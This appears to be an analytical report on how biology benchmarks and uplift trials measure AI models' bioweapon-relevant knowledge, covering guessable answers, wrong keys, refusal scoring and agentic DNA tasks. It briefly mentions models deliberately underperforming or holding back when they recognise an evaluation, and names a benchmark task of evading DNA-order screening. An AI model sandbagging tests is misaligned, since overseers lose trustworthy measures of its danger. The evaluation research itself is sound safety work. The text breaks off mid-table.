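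Real knowledge probably explains part of the result, though. Some options are true or false whatever the question, so a biologist who saw one true and three false claims about how a virus copies itself could pick the true one without reading the question. Some of the 405 questions may therefore be fair tests of knowledge. The 46% from choosing the longest option is cleaner evidence, because that requires no knowledge of biology.

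O'Brien and colleagues set aside the 405 guessable questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. A fairly small model they had trained on unfiltered data scored 52.79% on the whole set, 73.33% on the 405 and 43.20% on the 868. Under the guessing formula for four options, which assumes blind guessing, a model that scores 52.79% knows about 37% of the answers. If it instead picks the longest option whenever it doesn't know, and this works 46% of the time, it knows only about 13%.

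How a model guesses matters less for strong models. A model that scores 85% knows about 80% of the answers if it guesses blindly on the rest, and about 72% if it picks the longest option instead. Guessable answers therefore can't explain most of a frontier model's high score, but they can badly distort research on removing knowledge from small models.

O'Brien and colleagues trained a model after filtering out text related to biological threats, and it still got 56.79% of the guessable questions right, compared with 33.87% of the others. They also tried a format that never shows the model the options side by side. The evaluator calculates how likely the model is to write each answer, adjusts for length and counts the most likely one as the model's choice. In this format, the models trained on filtered data did about as well as chance.

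O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on biology papers that another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had rewritten to contain errors. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions often went up. Incorrect biology should not teach a model correct facts, so the team suspected that the biology-related text had helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

The longest-option result also casts doubt on the unlearning result that Li and colleagues announced with WMDP. They took Zephyr-7B's near-chance score as a sign that the knowledge was gone. But a model that had forgotten only its biology could still have used clues such as option length, which are enough to score 46%. The method may have disrupted how Zephyr-7B handled biology questions in general, in which case the low score is weaker evidence of forgetting.

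A format that allows guessing can also hide differences between models. Reed and colleagues noticed that o3 matched o1's 59% on the single-choice version of SecureBio's virology questions but beat it 44% to 35% on the multiple-response version. The question sets differed slightly, but the single-choice version seems to have hidden a real improvement, perhaps because it was already saturated. The Gryphon questions are also single-choice, and outsiders can't check whether models could answer them from the options alone.

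Guessable answers are a fairly safe flaw in a test meant to rule out danger. They raise scores, so a model that still scores low probably lacks the knowledge.

### Wrong answer keys

When the answer key is wrong, a model loses points for a correct answer. The clearest evidence of this problem comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to make the frontier models of the day fail. In July 2025, FutureHouse published an audit of it, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong*.

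*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using its own literature-search agent and independent specialists. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

The makers had kept only questions that frontier models got wrong, which tends to raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key, and the models answer 70% of the sound questions correctly and match a wrong key 5% of the time. Of every 100 submitted questions, the filter keeps 28.5 sound ones and 4.75 with wrong keys, so the error rate rises from 5% to 14%. The increase is larger with better models. If they answer 90% of the sound questions correctly, the filter keeps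 only 9.5 sound ones and the error rate rises to 33%.

Careful review could have removed these errors, but experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse later released a smaller, vetted version of the question set.

FutureHouse's estimate may be too high, since published papers can also be wrong. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, put the error rate at 18% after its own checks. Even at that rate, a chemist or biologist who answered every question correctly would score only about 82%. A much higher score would be suspicious, because a model can match a wrong answer in the key only by luck, by making the same mistake as the question writer or by having seen the answers.

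Humanity's Last Exam is a general test, so its error rate does not carry over directly to WMDP or VCT, which experts reviewed separately. If VCT had an error rate of 30%, its ceiling would be about 70%, well above the best score of 57.8%. At the same error rate, GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 68% on World-Class Bio would be close to the ceiling.

The Gryphon set's expert baseline also raises questions about its answer key. The experts' most common answer matched the key on only 80% of the 60 questions and differed on about 12. Those 12 may just be very hard, since OpenAI meant the questions to be obscure. But if some of the key's answers to those 12 are wrong, a model that knew as much as the experts combined would score about 80% and have little room to improve. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored about 84% with refusals counted as correct, roughly where such a ceiling would be.

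Wrong answer keys lower experts' scores too, so comparing a model with an expert baseline is more reliable than using its raw percentage. Evaluators could underestimate a strong model if they treat the gap between its score and 100% as a measure of what it doesn't know.

### Refused questions

Whether GPT-6 Astra reaches the threshold on the Gryphon set depends entirely on how refusals are counted. The model got 38 of the 60 questions right, below the threshold of 48. OpenAI's adjustment raised the score to 54 by also counting 16 replies in which Astra refused or avoided a full answer for safety reasons. The other six answers were wrong. On OpenAI's other three High-level tests, the treatment of refusals doesn't change the verdict.

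If OpenAI had left refused questions out, as SecureBio does, Astra would have scored 38 out of 44, or about 86%.

| Treatment of the 16 refused questions | Right answers | Questions counted | Score | Above the 80% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38 | 60 | 63.3% | No |
| Leave them out | 38 | 44 | 86.4% | Yes |
| Count them as correct | 54 | 60 | 90.0% | Yes |

To reach the threshold, Astra would have needed correct answers to ten of the 16 questions it declined. With blind guesses, it would get about four right and almost never ten. If it knew these answers as well as it knew the others, it would get about 14. The second assumption seems closer to the truth, because OpenAI trains the model to decline dangerous questions, not difficult ones. I would therefore put Astra above the threshold, although its raw score is below it.

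SecureBio's method assumes that the questions a model refuses are about as hard as the ones it answers, which is a risky assumption when the model refuses a lot. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and scored higher on the rest than GPT-5.5 did on nearly the whole test. The questions Claude Opus 4 answered may have been easier, so its higher score doesn't show that it knew more. SecureBio marks such results on its charts as a warning.

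OpenAI's method has the opposite weakness. It counts refusals as correct, so a model that refused all 60 Gryphon questions would score 100%, and training a model to be more cautious would make it look more knowledgeable. The adjusted scores are therefore a poor way to compare models over time. They work better for ruling out danger, because a model that scores below the threshold even when its refusals count as correct doesn't have the tested knowledge at that level.

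Testers can avoid much of this uncertainty by using a version of the model without refusal training. Anthropic tests several versions during training, including some without safeguards, and takes the highest score among them. OpenAI used such a version in its tests for the Critical level.

Another method is to calculate how likely the model is to begin its reply with A, B, C or D, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for testing open models, does. The tester can then compare the four probabilities even if the model would have declined to answer. This only works for single-choice questions, and it may underestimate models that need to reason before they answer.

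Readers can't interpret a low score unless they know which safeguards were active during the test and how the developer adapted the test to them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard that would have developers report both. Models can also deliberately underperform, so a low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer correctly.

### Can leakage explain the rise in scores?

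Leaked answers can't explain the whole rise in scores, because models have also done well on unpublished questions. Astra correctly answered 38 of the 44 Gryphon questions it attempted, which is some evidence of this, although the set's single-choice format allows clever guessing.

SecureBio's three unpublished question sets, on which GPT-5.5 beat nearly every specialist, are better evidence. GPT-5.5 refused none of the molecular biology questions, 0.1% of the human pathogen questions and about 5% of the World-Class Bio questions, so its scores hardly depend on how SecureBio treated refusals. SecureBio modelled the molecular biology and human pathogen sets on VCT, which is hard to pass by guessing, and World-Class Bio requires written answers. Leaked questions, guessing and generous treatment of refusals therefore don't seem to explain these results.

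Private questions can still leak. Evaluators usually have to send them to the developer's servers to test a model, and if the developer trained on the saved questions, the set would be contaminated even though nobody had published it. But models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all made large gains on VCT, so several companies would have had to do this to explain the general trend. I think it is much more likely that the models learned a lot of biology.

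Leakage could still explain part of the scores on public sets. Models score close to the maximum on most of those sets, but they answer only about half to two-thirds of SecureBio's private questions correctly. The private questions are harder and mostly in stricter formats, so the gap doesn't show how much leakage contributes. The private fifth of LAB-Bench and the 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues held back would give a fairer comparison, because they were written alongside the public questions.

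## Does a high score mean that a person could do harm?

By 2026, the best models outscored nearly every specialist on SecureBio's virology questions, and leaked answers or lucky guesses can't explain most of that lead. But evaluators give those questions to the model alone, while OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's ASL-3 protections concern what a person with little training could do with the model's help. To infer that from a score, evaluators have to assume that a novice can get the right answer from the model and use it in hands-on work. The novice also needs equipment and materials, and has to succeed at every step of a long process.

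### From a right answer to a finished experiment

A test question already contains much of what a novice would have to work out. The question about a dense, gummy loaf describes the fault in a baker's terms and leaves out irrelevant details. A beginner just sees a disappointing loaf and may not think to mention how long the dough rose or how warm the kitchen was. The model then has to answer a worse question than the one in the test, and the beginner probably won't notice if the answer is wrong.

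A correct answer may not be enough for a person to do harm. Someone told to knead dough until it is elastic still has to learn what elastic dough feels like by kneading it. Laboratory work depends on the same kind of tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. It also requires equipment, which an answer doesn't provide.

The chance of finishing the whole process is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

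where each p is the chance of completing one step, given that the person has completed the steps before it. Suppose there are five steps and a novice has a 50% chance at each. The novice finishes 3.1% of the time. If a model raises the chance at one step to 90%, the novice finishes 5.6% of the time. Even perfect help at that step would only double the original figure, to 6.25%, because the other four steps are as hard as before. Modest help at every step does more: five steps at 60% give 7.8%.

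A model's excellent score on one step therefore can't show that a novice is likely to finish. The model's help with that step may still matter if many people try, because the expected number of successes in 1,000 attempts would rise from 31 to 56.

The formula can also make a process look harder than it is, because people who fail a step can often repeat it. With three independent tries at each step, the chance per step rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of finishing all five rises to 51%. Real tries are not independent, since a novice who doesn't know what went wrong will probably repeat the mistake. Good troubleshooting advice would help most at that point, which is a reason to take VCT and ProtocolQA more seriously than tests of textbook facts.

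A person can also complete some steps by more than one route. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that treating such a step as a single hurdle understates the chance of success. If a person has two independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working, at least one works 51% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps therefore doesn't favour either side of the argument until someone measures those probabilities.

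### Why sceptics wanted harder tests

In August 2024, Luca Righetti, later a senior author of the largest laboratory trial, illustrated the problem with an imagined AI company whose models keep passing tests. The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, had recently tested models on expert-written questions whose answers were hard to find with a search engine. The best models matched biology PhD students who had internet access and an hour per question. On 101 microbiology questions, the institute had seen accuracy rise from about 5% to 60% in two years.

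Righetti thought these results were impressive but too weak to justify costly measures such as locking down a model's weights or pausing development. The questions tested knowledge, but making anything in biology also requires adapting a written procedure to a particular laboratory. Even if the next model could also troubleshoot procedures, a layperson might not know what to ask it. He too thought such tests were better at ruling danger out than ruling it in.

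He worried that models could match experts on every available test by 2025 or 2026 while decision-makers still found the evidence weak. He was largely right about the scores. But OpenAI and Anthropic did add safeguards without conclusive evidence, though these were less burdensome than a pause.

Righetti proposed working backwards from a test strong enough to change sceptics' minds. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000 and a garage-style laboratory, and would have to find the procedure, buy the equipment and learn the hand skills alone. He left open whether a 5% success rate would be alarming, or only a 50% one.

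Four months later, researchers from universities and AI companies made a broader objection. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued that access to information is only an early stage of a biological attack. The later stages require specialist training, equipment and materials, and they cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. They knew of no study that had measured how help with information affected the later stages. They wanted researchers to analyse the whole chain, and concluded that current language models did not pose an immediate risk.

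Their case for studying the whole chain is strong, but their reassurance is less well supported. It relied on a few small studies whose methods they called immature, and a small study that finds no significant difference may have missed one. The figure of 30,000 also applies to the time before models could replace any part of a specialist's training, and a model that did so would increase it.

### The planning studies of January 2024

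In the earliest study that Peppin and colleagues reviewed, from 2023, Soice and colleagues gave small groups of students with no scientific training access to chatbots and asked them to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But no group worked with only the internet, and without that comparison the study couldn't show whether the students would have done as well with a search engine.

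In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and language models worked in groups to write attack plans. Some groups had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts' scores for the two sets of plans did not differ significantly, and RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk".

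RAND's participants worked in 15 groups of three, according to Walsh (2024), who reviewed the study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Each group produced one plan, so RAND was comparing only about 15 plans, too few to detect anything but a large effect. Walsh thought that neither this study nor the one OpenAI published the same month was conclusive, and that both were more useful as guides to designing better research.

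*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) tested 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone completed written tasks covering the stages of making a biological threat, using the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive.

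The experts gained more than three times as much as the students, though neither gain was statistically significant. If the difference is real, it is a problem for tests that measure only novices' gains, because people who already have laboratory skills can ask better questions and judge the answers.

Both studies are now dated, since their models are several generations old and their participants only wrote plans. The studies' main contribution was the comparison with an internet-only group, which later trials kept.

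### Novices answering questions with a model

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, measured how much of a model's ability people gain by using it. The study gave 57 novices biology questions and coding problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

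The novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of a right answer (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose a little more than threefold, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure compares odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

Novices scored 27.7% on VCT with models and 5.1% without them. The virologists in SecureBio's baseline averaged about 22%. Novices with models also beat experts on two of the other three benchmarks that had an expert baseline.

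These results come from a small sample. Only ten of the 57 novices worked on the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 did the coding and longer problems, usually one problem each. Some participants had evaluated language models before and may have been better at prompting than ordinary novices.

The models usually scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to believe when models disagreed. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

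A novice can match a model's score on a multiple-choice test by copying its answers, yet these novices scored well below it. Laboratory work requires far more than copying, so a model's score alone probably overstates how much the model helps novices, at least those who use it the way these did.

For one of the longer problems, a virology design task, the researchers gave every participant the published paper that described the underlying method. Novices with only the internet scored 58.2%, and those with models scored 53.4%. The models may have helped on other tasks mainly by finding information, which would explain why they added nothing once everyone had the key paper. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the human participants' prompt and the models refused some requests.

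The UK AI Security Institute found a similar gain when novices wrote out a procedure instead of answering questions. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, novices with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. That increase in odds would raise a 10% success rate to 34%, or a 50% rate to 82%. CSIS noted that this was evidence about writing procedures, not carrying them out.

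### Novices in the laboratory

Only a trial in a wet lab can test whether people can carry out procedures, and until recently such trials were tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Over three days, they tried to put a gene into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five had the internet and o1, and the other five had only the internet.

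On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about 26% of the time for the first result and 50% for the second. Mass spectrometry confirmed the protein in samples from three people with o1 and two without.

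Another problem with the pilot's design was that staff helped participants who got stuck, so some people in the internet group finished with help that a lone attacker wouldn't have. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged that their task could not distinguish well between the groups, because most people completed it without AI.

The researchers learned more from watching volunteers use the models. In an earlier version of the study, a chatbot that could see and hear kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. o1 avoided this problem, but its answers were often so detailed that they slowed people down. A static test would probably miss both faults, because a grader sees one finished answer and doesn't have to use it at a machine.

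The largest trial so far came from the research group Active Site. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

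Together, the tasks modelled how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. They began with a pipetting exercise and ended with measuring RNA. The core sequence in between was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce the virus. Participants received goals but no procedures, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Those given language models could use the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups received four hours of training in using language models before anyone knew who would get them.

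Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

So few people finished because the work was much harder than anyone had predicted. The researchers chose their sample size using optimistic assumptions. Subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) were also too optimistic.

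| Completed the core sequence | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The forecasters expected models to more than double the success rate. This is some evidence that people who know the field overestimate how much a high-scoring model will help, although they also overestimated how many people would succeed without a model.

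Results on the individual tasks were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The group with models also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

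After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences between participants. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any positive effect at 85.5%. This is the best available estimate of uplift in laboratory work, but they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval includes a small negative effect.

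Gains of this size could matter if they multiplied across tasks, but the trial showed no sign that they did. If three tasks in a row were each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be 2.9 times as likely to succeed. The same statistical model estimated only a 1.32-fold gain for completing the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

### Why good scores did not carry over

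The Active Site trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues used many of the same models. In Zhang's study, the models more than tripled novices' accuracy on questions and coding problems. In the Active Site trial, the best estimate was a gain of about 40% in laboratory work. The participants, tasks and measures differed, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is large.

Part of the explanation is that the models gave bad advice on one of the hardest tasks, assembling DNA. They often suggested the wrong fragments and reagents. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues had picked these models partly for their scores on benchmarks of cloning, which involves this kind of assembly, so a high score evidently didn't guarantee reliable help with the task.

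Novices may also have been poor at getting help from the models. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to show a model what went wrong. Yet people who used the models more were not measurably more likely to succeed at cell culture, nor were those who uploaded more images, so too little use was probably not the main problem. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use takes more skill than four hours of training provides.

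Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model. During the trial, people with models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Someone who has never cultured cells may learn more from watching another person do it than from reading a correct description, as critics who stress tacit knowledge would expect.

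More than half of the novices in the trial succeeded at cell culture with the internet alone, which also surprised those critics. The researchers had expected novices to struggle because cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, which people usually learn from a mentor. Tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier there than they had assumed, and the low completion rates came mainly from DNA assembly and virus production. Evaluators therefore can't treat "wet-lab skill" as a single barrier, because the difficulty depends on the technique.

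Whether a person could do harm also depends on their resources and expertise, which CSIS compares to a partly built ladder that AI can add rungs to. A trained biologist with access to a laboratory starts much higher than a novice, so the same advice could be enough for the biologist to do harm but not for the novice. Neither laboratory trial included trained biologists, so the trials provide little evidence about people who already have bench skills and lack only specialised knowledge.

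### Informational and operational uplift

By 2026, researchers were using these results to separate different kinds of uplift. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, which begin with agent selection and planning and end with avoiding detection. Information is the main barrier at the planning stage. Later stages depend mostly on physical materials, tacit skill or getting past institutional checks such as the screening of DNA orders.

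At the planning stage, they judge uplift to be large and close to its ceiling, because models already score near the maximum on the long-form biology questions that test it. At the stage of modifying a biological agent, tests such as VCT show substantial uplift that is still growing. For the process as a whole, they call measured uplift low and uncertain.

Their evidence on the whole process comes mostly from Anthropic's trials with experts. Participants with access to Claude Opus 4 had raw scores for written protocols 1.82 times those of the comparison group, and with Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat a twofold gain as a warning sign. It later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the reports gave no confidence intervals, so the rise and the later dip may both be due to chance. Models that recognise an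 uplift trial might also give less help than they could.

These trials are weaker evidence about physical work than their role in the argument suggests, because participants only wrote protocols. The trials can show whether experts plan better with a model, but not whether anyone can carry out the plan.

Anterola and colleagues hoped to derive a common danger threshold for all AI companies by estimating the expected harm from a model. For hacking, they had simulated networks and data on attacks. For biology, they concluded that no single existing test covered the whole process, was accepted across the field and still left models room to score higher. They also could not check estimates for biology against history, because sophisticated biological attacks are almost unknown.

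Only the requirements for a threshold could be specified. Experts would estimate how much a model raises the chance of success at each stage, with margins of uncertainty, and a computer simulation would combine the estimates. The threshold would be met only if the gain at the physical and hands-on stages were large enough. Expert-level scores on VCT and ProtocolQA would be only a precondition, because gains in information alone might leave the chance of success unchanged.

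That is a sensible role for a static test, but it assumes that the physical stages remain the bottleneck. Anterola and colleagues expect laboratory automation to weaken that barrier, since instructions that a machine can carry out don't require manual skill. They also cite a 2025 paper in which Brent and McKelvey dispute that tacit knowledge is as protective as people think. The evidence Anterola and colleagues gather shows growing capability and automation, but it doesn't show a novice completing the process.

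### The case for acting on scores anyway

A serious defence of static tests starts from how little the trials can rule out. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If ten people had finished with models and five without, the result still wouldn't have been statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

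The trial is good evidence against a huge effect but poor evidence against a moderate one. Suppose someone thought beforehand that no effect and a doubling of the odds were equally likely. A trial like this gives a non-significant result about 95% of the time if the model is useless, and 64% of the time if the model doubles the odds. By Bayes' rule, a non-significant result should therefore lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%. The same calculation for a tripling lowers its probability from 50% to 22%. The actual counts, which slightly favoured the internet group, lower both probabilities a little further.

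The trial also tested models that are now more than a year old. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants only on day 28, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The best VCT score has risen from 43.8% to 57.8% since mid-2025, and models with biological tools make fewer errors in the sequence work that participants failed at in DNA assembly. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, since it supplied the materials and the laboratory and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one process.

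Cost makes it hard to answer this question with more trials. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence about AI and biological risk in four tiers. Theoretical arguments are the weakest and cheapest. Evaluations, which include question sets and agentic tasks, rank above them, followed by uplift trials in real laboratories and then actual attacks or near misses. A benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a trial large enough to be informative costs millions. Researchers might manage one trial a year, and companies release several models in that time.

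SecureBio compares evaluations to the test-tube studies that drug researchers do before clinical trials. The comparison is fair, but it also points to a weakness of static tests, because a drug that works in a test tube often fails in patients. Drug regulators use test-tube results to decide what to study next and would not approve a drug on those results alone. SecureBio makes a static test, VCT, and argues for such tests, but it also lists their faults, including the poorly understood link between scores and harm.

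SecureBio's strongest argument is that a developer who wrongly treats a harmless model as dangerous loses some revenue and inconveniences legitimate scientists, while one who wrongly clears a dangerous model could cause many deaths. A developer that waits for a laboratory trial to prove uplift chooses to risk the worse mistake. SecureBio adds that a model's usefulness may not rise smoothly with its scores. AI coding agents spread quickly once they became good enough for everyday work, and evaluators might not know in advance where a similar threshold lies in biology.

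OpenAI gave its 2024 study this kind of early-warning role, describing the method as a possible "tripwire" that would show the need for further investigation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons*. A tripwire can be useful even if it often gives false alarms, provided that someone investigates each one and the response is proportionate. High scores justify minor precautions, such as blocking dangerous requests, much more easily than they justify halting development.

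SecureBio proposes making scores more informative by looking for "correlates of uplift". Doctors use the level of antibodies in a person's blood to estimate how well a vaccine protects them, because earlier trials linked the two. Similarly, researchers could look at where a model misled people in a laboratory trial, then check whether a benchmark on the same technique would have detected the error. If scores on that benchmark rose with success in the laboratory across several models, evaluators could use it to estimate uplift from each new release without repeating the trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend much the same approach.

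One trial can't establish a link between a model's benchmark score and what people can do with its help. The groups in a single trial differ only in whether they have AI, and participants in the Active Site trial could switch between models, so their results can't show which model's score predicted success. Researchers would need to repeat the trial with stronger models and see whether participants' success rises with the models' scores. Hong and colleagues kept the chat logs and search histories from all 39 sessions, so they can at least check which mistakes that held people back would still occur with a newer model.

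## What do question sets miss when a model can use tools?

In the laboratory trials, a model gave advice and a person did the work, but models can also do part of the work themselves. Developers call a model an agent when it uses tools to work towards a goal until it finishes or gives up. A static test shows little about how well an agent works, because the model answers each question once and gets no feedback.

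### The agent's loop

An agent repeatedly plans a step, acts, reads the result and corrects its plan. The software around the model, often called a scaffold, runs each command the model writes and adds the output to the text the model reads next.

Suppose a bakery asks an agent which loaf sold best last year. The agent writes a short program to add up the sales, and the program fails because the file has dates in two formats. The agent reads the error message, fixes the program and gets a total, but the sales for March are missing. A question set can test whether a model knows how to add up a column, but not whether it would act on the error message or notice the missing month.

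Question sets can underestimate a model with tools, because it can look up facts it doesn't know, and it can run a faulty program it has written, see the error and try again. Question sets can also overestimate such a model, because it may know every step of a job and still fail to carry them all out.

Some arithmetic shows how large both errors can be. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a step works, and d the chance that the model notices when an attempt has failed. If the model tries again whenever it notices a failure, it completes the step with probability

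s = p / (1 − (1 − p)d)

and completes n such steps in a row with probability sⁿ. A question about the step measures p at best. With p = 0.5, a model that never notices its failures completes the step half the time. A model that notices 90% of them completes it 91% of the time, and one that notices 99% completes it 99% of the time.

Suppose two models would each score 50% on questions about the steps of a 32-step task. The one that notices 90% of its failures would finish the task about 5% of the time, and the one that notices 99% would finish 73% of the time. A model that scored 95% on the questions but never noticed a failure would finish 19% of the time. The formula overstates agents' success rates because it assumes that retries are independent, and an agent's retries are no more independent than a novice's.

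Tools also make static tests less reliable for ruling out danger, which is the tests' most valuable use. An agent may be able to find the knowledge it lacks on the web, so a model that scores low without a browser could still be dangerous with one.

### Handling DNA with code

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three DNA-handling tasks. The models had to design short pieces of DNA that a laboratory can join into a longer sequence, redesign such pieces so that the checks DNA suppliers run on orders would miss them, and write a program for a laboratory robot that measures and mixes the liquids. They had a command line and a code interpreter, and software graded their work.

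Each model attempted each task ten times. For the expert baseline, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with PhDs or equivalent industry experience who could also program. The experts had up to five hours per task and worked for 175 hours in total. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.33 on designing the pieces, 0.22 on avoiding the checks and 0.20 on programming the robot.

Every model beat the median expert on every task it did not refuse. Models did best where published instructions exist. Two models got perfect scores on the robot task in all ten runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on designing the pieces, although it refused more than half of those attempts. Models did worst at avoiding the checks, for which there is no published procedure. Scores on that task ranged from 0.39 to 0.78 across only four models, because three others refused every attempt and another refused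 over 90%.

A question set would have trouble testing whether a model can find an unpublished solution, because the question writer has to know the answer in advance. For an agentic task, the evaluator only needs a way to check whether a submitted design works. Experts also don't have to agree on an answer beforehand, which had become difficult in virology.

The comparison with experts favors the models because all three tasks reward programming. A biologist would normally design DNA pieces with a dedicated program or by hand, but Liu and colleagues framed the tasks as coding problems, and several experts made coding errors. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a summary for general readers, notes that experts lagged most consistently in coding. SecureBio suggests that the task of avoiding the checks may be the most relevant to biosecurity, since it depends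 more on biological creativity and is the one where experts were most competitive.

Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini. A human assistant gave the model the instructions for a commercial kit, photographs of the robot and the positions of the liquids, and the model wrote the robot's program. When the program failed to compile, the assistant passed on the exact error message, and the model consistently fixed the error in one revision. All three experiments produced the right DNA.

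The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because it didn't always check its work thoroughly in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory the human assistant kept returning errors until the program compiled. This in effect raised d, the chance of noticing a failure. Three successes are still weak evidence of reliability, because a procedure that works only 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row about once in 20.

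In the Active Site trial, models often told novices to use the wrong fragments for assembling DNA. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from around the time of that trial, scored 0.96 on the ABC-Bench task of designing DNA pieces when it could write and run code. The two tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that chat advice can understate what a model of the same generation can do with tools.

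### Running a design program

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can use biological AI models, which are trained on biological data for tasks such as predicting a protein's shape or proposing new proteins. The agents had to redesign a protein from a virus that infects humans. The researchers, who work at SecureBio, withheld the virus's name and the scoring details.

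ABLE has one planning task and eight execution tasks. The agent's work includes finding the protein's structure in a public database, preparing the file, choosing suitable programs, running one of them and ranking the resulting designs. Each execution task comes with the correct results of earlier steps, so a failure on one task doesn't affect later ones. Of the 15 models tested, seven refused every task, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, for seven of the other eight. Grok 4 has no planning score.

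| | Write a plan | Choose a design program | Run the program | Rank the designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
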